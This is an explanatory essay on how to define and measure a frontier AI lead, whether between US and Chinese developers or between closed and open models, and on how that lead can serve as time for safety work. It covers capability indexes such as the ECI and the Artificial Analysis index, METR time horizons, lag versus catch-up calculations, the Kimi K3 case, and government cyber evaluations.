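# Defining and measuring a frontier AI lead as a safety margin

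## What a lead is and why it could pay for safety

A lead in artificial intelligence is the distance between the developer with the most capable AI (the leader) and a rival behind it (the follower). Either can be a company or a country. Businesses and governments watch leads for commercial and military reasons. Researchers who worry that people could lose control of advanced AI watch them because a lead can give a developer time for safety work. If rivals are close behind, a developer can hardly stop to test and repair its systems, because a less careful rival would overtake it. With a large enough lead, it can stop for a while and still be first. The lead then works as a safety margin, and its size depends on what one measures.

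### How frontier models come about, and who makes them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer starts with pretraining, in which a very large neural network learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and other data. To make the model useful, the developer then rewards it for solving problems and following instructions (reinforcement learning) and tries to make it reliably do what people intend (alignment). In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a 2026 flagship model, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The developer's own staff use the model first, often to build its successor. The developer may release it to the public later or not at all. The release delay is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its public release. Some releases are partial. Anthropic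 gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, according to *2028* (2026), the company's policy paper on competition with China. Safety work can lengthen any of these stages, and each delay gives rivals more time.

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, and their scores are close. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted statistically to many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from OpenAI on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. In June 2026, first place went to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored less than one point above OpenAI's best model, well inside the margin of error. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 in September 2026. Meta's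 best model scored 48, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 42. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never fewer than four.

### The alignment tax, and spending a lead to pay it

The alignment tax is the usual name for whatever extra it takes to build an AI system safely. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developer time, additional computing power and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had already described the tax in terms of time in his 2017 article "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence),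 which is on the reading list of EA Forum's *Alignment tax*.

If the tax were zero, any developer could build the safe version at no disadvantage. At the other extreme, aligning a system would destroy all its performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the LessWrong entry, the tax is likely to fall somewhere in between, and there are two ways to deal with it, both drawn from Christiano. Developers can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. A lead helps with both, since the leader can use the extra months to make its own system safe and to find methods that lower the tax for everyone else.

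A leader that is N months ahead can spend up to about N months on safety before a less careful rival catches up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead." He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down knowing that it will fall behind. Burning a lead is attractive because one cautious company can do it without a treaty, a law or a rival's consent. But the lead may be very short if everyone races in order to have one to burn.

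In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky (2023) writes out an argument between two colleagues at a company without a lead. One wants to hold off until somebody can show that the risk is low. When that fails, she proposes lobbying for regulation, then better security against spies, and finally just a bigger share of the budget for safety research. Her colleague rejects every proposal, saying that competitors would get ahead. In Karnofsky's hopeful case, a company can avoid this response because it is "months ahead of all of the competition, in some relevant sense." It could put its money, best people and AI systems into safety research and publish the results.

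A reader of the essay objected that every company will believe it is the careful one and take the idea as permission to keep pushing ahead. The reader also asked how a company would know when to stop. Karnofsky acknowledged the concern and replied that much work remained to make a pause likely. The objection is sound. A lead gives a company room to slow down, but the company still has to choose to do so.

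People disagree about how strong the incentive to race is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a game in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this framing can make the problem look harder than it is, and gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your side rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if only the rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. Rushing is better if the rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, it raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may well not be worth that. Each side then wants to do what the other does, but neither can be sure what that will be. A lead eases this problem because, while it lasts, the leader can hold back without knowing the follower's intentions.

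The value of extra months for safety work depends on when they come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have given researchers little to work on, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Amodei compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. This is the judgment of the head of Anthropic, a company in the race. A year or two is also far longer than any one company's lead, so his plan relies on coordination among companies and then among governments.

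### "In some relevant sense"

Karnofsky explains his phrase by saying that the competition would need months to catch up. This is a forecast of the catch-up time, which is how long the follower will need from now to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures instead give the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The two can differ widely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, puts the raw US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

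Karnofsky's earlier essay, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, measures the lead differently. It imagines a company, Magma, that has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying comparable AI. By this measure, a rival that had built such a system but kept it in the laboratory would not yet have ended Magma's lead.

Estimates of the gap differ even among people who look only at existing models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests and about two months behind on the results DeepSeek chose to report. Two weeks earlier, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) had quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent and called it "effectively closed". In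 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3 percent, which is higher than Stanford's figure and so presumably comes from a different measure. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported Chinese models falling up to nine months behind.

These figures need not contradict each other. In CAISI's results DeepSeek's model was six percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of hard science questions and 34 points behind on a task that required rewriting programs in another language. Anyone who quotes a lead has already picked the tests and the unit. The candidates are these:

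- Calendar time: how many months ago did the leader have a model as good as the follower's best one today?
- Benchmark points, on one test or on a combined scale such as the ECI: how much better does the leader's model do on the same tasks now?
- Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a reference date: how much more would the follower have to put into training to match the leader?
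- Unreleased capability: what can the leader's best internal model do that its public models cannot?
- Compute stock, meaning the chips that a developer has at its disposal: who will be able to train and run more AI from now on?

The same gap can look quite different in two of these units. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models of 2026 were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. That is two points a month, but the conversion holds only while the pace of progress stays the same. The American lead over China looks modest in months but larger in computing power. Anthropic's paper puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

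### Whose lead, and over whom

A definition of a lead must also specify who is ahead of whom. In September 2026 Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index, while the United States was months ahead of China. If Anthropic had stopped work then because the United States was ahead of China, OpenAI would have passed it with its next improvement. No single American company holds the national lead, so the companies can use it for safety only by acting together, either by agreement or because their government requires it.

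That is why published plans allow different amounts of time in the two cases. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows two to nine months where a company uses its own lead and one to three years where the US government secures the time. A company can lose its lead to a domestic or a foreign rival, and the scenario in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives a responsible leader one to twelve months before one of them overtakes it. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation that would slow companies within one country, and he thinks restraint between countries is even harder because no government stands above them. AI Futures Project proposes that American companies use the national lead to slow down together, and speed up again if China comes close to dominance.

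People also want the national lead for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's paper calls for democracies to lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months over China. Safety is part of its case, because a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release products without prudent precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. Much of the rest concerns military power and political influence. Those are reasons against using the lead for safety work, since each month used that way shortens the advantage by a month. A government that values the lead for its own sake may protect it for years and never agree to use it for safety.

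### Two developers six months apart

Suppose a leader and a follower each advance one step a month on a capability scale. On January 1 the leader is at step 12 and the follower is at step 6, so the capability gap is six steps. The backward-looking lag is six months, because the leader was at step 6 on the previous July 1. If the leader stops now, the follower reaches step 12 on the coming July 1, so the catch-up time is also six months.

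Suppose making the step-12 system safe takes four months of the leader's full effort. The leader finishes on May 1 with the follower at step 10, and is still two months ahead. If the work takes nine months, the follower catches up on July 1 with three months of the work left. The spendable lead is the part of a lead that the leader can give up for safety work without being overtaken by a rival. In this example, it is the full six months.

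The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed it gains half a step a month while the follower gains a whole one, so the follower takes twelve months to catch up, at step 18. In general, a leader that continues at a fraction *s* of its old speed has 6 / (1 − *s*) months before the follower catches up. If speed is proportional to effort, the leader puts the same six months' worth of work into safety whether it stops or slows down. Slowing down spreads that work over a longer time and lets some of it happen on more capable systems.

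If the follower is foreign and a domestic rival is at step 11, the leader's spendable lead falls to one month. The country's spendable lead is still six months, but the leader can't use the other five unless the domestic rival slows down too.

The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers can use distillation, training their models on the outputs of a stronger one, and they lose that help when the leader stops. The example also assumes that both developers' best models are publicly known and that progress continues at the same rate each month, which stops being true once AI does a growing share of the research.

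## Measuring the gap with benchmark scores

The two developers in that example stood on numbered steps, but real models have benchmark scores, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A single benchmark is a poor measure of the gap between models. Nearly every model fails it when it is new, and a few years or even months later the best models all pass it, at which point researchers call it saturated. Models from different years often have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) still places them on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

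### From many tests to one number

The method resembles item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives every model a capability, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones.

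Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. Multiplying that gap by each slope gives about 0.37 and 0.97, which the formula converts to scores of 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

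The formula also works in reverse, from score to capability. Suppose one model was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59 percent, and another was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 48 percent. Although they share no test, the formula puts the first at 150 and the second at about 145. In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. This works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and publishes each ECI with a 90 percent interval. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose along a nearly straight line over time, which is informative because the calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

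Benchmark scores determine only the relative distances between models. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale while making the slopes shallower to match. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One ECI point is a twentieth of the improvement between those two models, and the zero point is arbitrary.

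A single number can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method also doesn't guarantee that equal distances mean equal progress. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI partly agrees. It says a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the things people care about may not rise in proportion. An eight-point lead near a dangerous capability could therefore provide a much larger or smaller safety margin than an eight-point lead did in 2024.

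### Two other indexes

Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in 2026 in the system card (the report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It is meant to detect whether Anthropic's own progress is speeding up. Anthropic took Epoch AI's method and data and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The calculation covers about 300 models. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the internal tests.

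The Artificial Analysis index, which often appears in news reports, is simpler. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each category counts for a quarter. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general ability, for a total of 26.0. No score can exceed 100. People choose the weights, and the average doesn't adjust for how hard a test is or how well it separates good models from better ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) objects to this and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, for which it works well.

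Average scores also can't be compared over time if the tests change. Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 with 63, but in September the leaders scored 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 in August (Willison, 2026). In September its replacement, V4.1 Flash, scored only 40 on the same index, yet still beat it (24/7 Wall St., *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model*, 2026). Scores fell even though the models had not become worse, evidently because Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tests, so a gap from August can't be compared with one from September. The ECI avoids this problem by keeping old tests in the calculation alongside new ones, although every model's value can shift a little when new results arrive.

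### Where "3 percent" came from

The record low that China Daily reported in October 2026 came from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Its analyst Robert Lea put the American lead at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The scores come from the LiveBench index, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the higher score.

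That percentage depends heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis' index, the same DeepSeek model scored 40 in the same month, against 53 for the leaders, which puts it 25 percent behind. Converting either percentage into a length of time requires knowing how fast scores on that index rise.

Bounded scores also compress differences near the top of the scale. In 2026, the best closed model led the best downloadable model by an average of eight ECI points, which is worth four months at that year's pace. On ARC-AGI, a follower at 141.4 and a leader at 149.4 would score 30 and 70 percent, a gap of 40 points. At 160 and 168, they would score 96 and 99 percent, a gap of less than 4 points, even though the lead on the ECI is the same. The effect also appears in real data. When scaling01 converted Artificial Analysis scores into ECI, a straight line fitted badly at both ends. Stretching out the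 bounded scores first, with the inverse of the logistic function, cut the average error by 37 percent.

This squeeze only partly explains the 2.3-point gap on LiveBench, because at around 82 percent the logistic curve is still more than half as steep as in the middle. With a slope like WeirdML's, the gap would correspond to about two ECI points, or roughly a month. With a slope like ARC-AGI's, it would be less than one ECI point. But a benchmark's real ceiling may be lower than 100 because some answers in its key are wrong, as Ho and colleagues mention. If LiveBench's ceiling were 85, the same two scores would be 4 to 11 ECI points apart, or about two to six months. The two scores alone aren't enough to determine LiveBench's real ceiling.

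Another reason not to rely on LiveBench is that it did worse than guessing the average when Ho and colleagues tested how well individual benchmarks predict the length of task a model can handle. That test was in 2025, and LiveBench may have improved since. Still, a 3 percent gap on LiveBench is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the ECI.

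The 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) depends on the zero point of a rating scale, which is arbitrary. The index draws on Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, and the difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, no prediction would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The difference in points is still meaningful, because with a 39-point lead the American model should win about 56 of every 100 votes against the Chinese one. The Next Web (2026) wrongly reported the gap in "percentage points".

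### A scale in hours

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a concrete unit, human working time. Its testers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the model's speed, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need far less than 12 hours to complete a 12-hour task.

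On this scale, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12. In July, scaling01 estimated the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, the best models of December 2026 would reach about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, though this is an extrapolation.

The horizon makes ECI points easier to interpret. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The two Claude models fit this fairly well, since their 5.4-point gap in Epoch AI's data predicts that one horizon is 2.1 times the other, and METR measured a ratio of about 2.4. By the same rule, an eight-point lead means the leader's horizon is about three times the follower's. If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take 4 hours. Ho and colleagues found that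 their combined scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62 percent.

Analysts now use this link to fill gaps in METR's results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, estimates horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 from AECI scores read off a chart, because Anthropic did not publish the scores in any other form. The gaps are wider for the follower. As of spring 2026, the newest Chinese model with a METR result appears to have been Kimi K2, from November 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 15 minutes at 80 percent, so the size of a lead measured in hours depends on the success rate required.

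### Public tests and private ones

Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark, and many of those questions end up in training data even if no one intends it. Developers can also train their models on similar tasks to raise their scores. Private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, make both harder.

A comparison from around spring 2026 measured how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones on private and public benchmarks. The researchers, who run one of the private benchmarks, took 8 private and 9 public benchmarks and set thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The analysis included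 about 110 such gaps. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Some benchmarks had not tested every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgments about which crossings to trust, and the researchers overruled some of them. Several of the private benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one, and closed models had some exposure to another, which would raise closed models' scores and make the private gap too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. All three reasoning benchmarks were also private, so part of the difference may come from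 the subject being tested rather than the secrecy.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The gap was eight months on CAISI's own tests and two months on the results DeepSeek chose, which is an even larger ratio. However, The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. Developers' selections can also be lopsided. scaling01 points out that the 35 results Moonshot AI published for Kimi K3 in July 2026 included nothing on cybersecurity and little serious mathematics.

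To counter selective reporting, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are high or low. It has no similar remedy for developers who train their models for the tests, and it accepts that the ECI overrates those models. It also says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more. If they do, the ECI understates the leader's advantage.

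### Too few hard tests, and too little effort

Combining benchmarks solves saturation better for old models than for new ones. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its AECI score had large error bars. Harder tests take time to help. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet and scores near zero carry little information. The leader's score is therefore the least certain on the scale, and the size of the lead depends directly on it.

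Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, which takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Anthropic counts only the best-scoring setting of each model in its AECI trend. Epoch AI uses consistent setups for the tests it runs itself, but many of its outside results come from testers who used different ones. According to scaling01, most benchmarks don't measure a model's best performance because that takes more time and money, and this probably makes the American lead look too small. The lead would look too small only if the leader's models gain more from the extra effort, which nobody has shown. The effect of elicitation can be large enough to matter. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79 percent and the benchmark's makers measured it at 85, a difference more than twice as large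 as the one between DeepSeek and Anthropic on LiveBench.

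## Turning a score gap into months

A developer deciding whether to pause has to plan in months, but benchmarks measure its lead in points. Analysts can convert points into months by measuring how long ago the leader had the follower's current score (the backward-looking lag) or by estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score (the catch-up time).

A graph of capability against time shows both the lag and the catch-up time. The leader's and follower's lines both rise, with the leader's above. The capability gap is the vertical distance between them today. The lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's position today back to the leader's line. The catch-up time is the horizontal distance from the leader's position today forward to the follower's line. That part of the follower's line lies in the future, so finding the catch-up time requires a forecast.

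If L(t) and F(t) are the capabilities of leader and follower at time t, the lag b and the catch-up time c are the numbers for which

L(t − b) = F(t) and F(t + c) = L(t)

When the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed, its line is the leader's line moved to the right by a fixed number of months, and b and c both equal that number; otherwise they differ. Suppose the gap is eight points, the leader has been gaining two points a month, and the follower gains one. The leader passed the follower's present level four months ago, but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the follower gained four points a month instead, the lag would still be four months, but the catch-up time would be two. For straight lines, the lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, and the catch-up time is the gap divided by the follower's speed.

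A lag measures how long the follower took to catch up in the past. If the follower today matches what the leader had five months ago, it took five months to reach that level. Anyone who uses a published lag as a forecast assumes that the next catch-up will take just as long. As scaling01 notes, a proper forecast requires assumptions about the follower's computing power and talent, and about how much AI will speed up its research.

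### When models come in jumps

In practice, scores rise in steps because developers release models every few weeks or months. A follower's new model almost never has exactly the same score as one of the leader's old models, and usually scores between two of them.

One solution is to count from the leader's model that scored just above the follower's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for open models. It defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. This makes the lag too short, because the follower has usually not quite matched that closed model. Counting from the leader's model that scored just below the follower's makes the lag too long, because the follower has already passed it. An analyst can report both numbers as a range or interpolate between them using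 the scores.

The alternative is to fit a smooth trend line to each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it favors neither side and shows whether the gap is growing. But the answer depends on the shape chosen for the line, and a smooth line hides sudden changes. A follower that has just sped up will look slow until it has released several more models. scaling01 counts one or two such changes in the past five years. One came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other, which is more debatable, came in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, when models began to do well at long tasks on their own.

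A follower's lag also depends on when it is measured. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. A follower that is five months behind on each release day and releases a better model every three months will be almost eight months behind just before the next release, and six and a half months behind on average.

### The case of Kimi K3

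On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that users see. China therefore had no lag on that test. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose, K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12.

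scaling01 then calculated K3's lag on two broader indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months between trend lines. More than half of the index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3.

Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 first estimated its ECI from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. scaling01 then calculated the ECI directly from Epoch AI's preliminary results, and the estimate fell to 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. K3 had done badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

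K3 scores 155.5, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The lag is 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro and 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex. K3's score is so close to GPT-5.3 Codex's that scaling01's interpolated estimate is also 5.3 months. The trend lines are 6.1 months apart.

These figures are approximate. In the data for Epoch AI's analysis of early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex has an ECI of 155.9, slightly above K3's. With that value, K3 would fall between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the range would be 5.3 to 7.1 months. The uncertainty in K3's own score has a larger effect on the lag. At the bottom of its interval, K3 is about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of 7.1 months, and at the top it is level with GPT-5.5 from April 2026, a lag of 2.8 months.

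None of this accounts for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on a limited basis on April 7. scaling01 converted the model's AECI score to an ECI of about 161. Its release doesn't change K3's lag, because K3 matches models from February and March. The lag would still be about five months if Mythos Preview had scored 200, even though Moonshot would need more than three years to reach that score at its recent pace.

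To estimate the catch-up time, scaling01 extended the trend lines until they reached 161. The line for the best Chinese models reaches it on March 7, 2027, and the line for Moonshot's models on December 23, 2026. scaling01 reports these as gaps of 11 and 8.6 months, counting from Mythos Preview's release in April. Counted from K3's release on July 16, more than three months later, the catch-up times are 7.7 months for China and 5.3 for Moonshot. Moonshot's catch-up time therefore did not exceed K3's lag. The forward-looking figures seem much larger mostly because scaling01 counted from April.

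Dividing the score gap by the lagging lab's pace gives a rough version of the same calculation. K3 was 5.5 points behind Mythos Preview, and scaling01 puts Moonshot's pace at 13.8 points a year, which gives 4.8 months. (Moonshot's trend line gives 5.3 months because K3 is a little above it.) The calculation uses Moonshot's pace because Moonshot is the lab that has to catch up. Anthropic's pace of 25 points a year would give only 2.6 months.

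The 90 percent band around the Chinese trend reaches Mythos Preview's score of 161 between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, about 5 to 11 months after K3's release. That range leaves out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, for which scaling01 gives an interval of 158 to 166. If the score is actually 166, Moonshot would need four more months.

The table matches each of scaling01's results with the question it answers. The last row uses the same forecast as the row above it but counts from July.

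| Result | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.6 months | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index, adjacent models | How long ago did an American company release a model about as useful for everyday work? |
| 4.4–5.3 months | Lag on the ECI, adjacent models | How long ago did an American company release a model about as capable across many kinds of tests? |
| 6.1 months | Lag on the ECI, trend lines | How far behind are Chinese developers in general, if K3 was partly luck? |
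| 11 months (China) or 8.6 (Moonshot) | Time from Mythos Preview's release until the follower matches it | How long will that model have kept its advantage in total? |
| 7.7 months (China) or 5.3 (Moonshot) | Time from K3's release until the follower matches Mythos Preview | If American companies had stopped in mid-July, how long would they have stayed ahead? |

The choice of index changes the lag the most. Switching from Artificial Analysis to the ECI adds almost four months, while switching from comparing adjacent models to comparing trend lines on the ECI adds less than one. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

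### Epoch AI's two series

A single model can be a fluke, so a long series of models is better evidence of how quickly followers usually catch up. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023.

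This method counts from the leader's model scoring just above, which shortens the lag. But it includes the days between Chinese releases, when the lag grows, so its average should be higher than an average of release-day figures like those for K3. The data end around December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch AI's later data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

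Epoch AI's other series compares open models with closed ones. The four-month lag for 2026 is an average over January 1 to May 28, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for catching up. It recalculates the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four.

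China's lag is seven months in one series, while the open models' lag is only three in the other, even though the series cover almost the same years and nearly all leading Chinese models are open. The lenient rule probably explains part of the difference. The American company Meta also released some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024, which shortened the open models' lag but not China's. An American developer worried about Chinese rivals should use the six-month figure for 2026 rather than the four-month one.

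### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Government testers have also measured lags, and their results differ by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. But on CAISI's own software test, whose tasks are not public, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months.

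In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The drop to six suggests that China was gaining, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The May results included the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek's model scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The July results included no abstract reasoning, so some of the apparent gain may come from leaving out a weak area.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compares open models with closed ones only in cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks, a lag of four months. On a long simulated attack on a company network, it gets only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It treats the lag as the time defenders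 have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's strongest hacking abilities and no safeguards. To know how long they have, defenders need the catch-up time, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

K3 did not match that jump in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of writing attacks on a web browser's software, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into months, but K3 was still behind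 models from April, so its lag on these tasks was at least three months.

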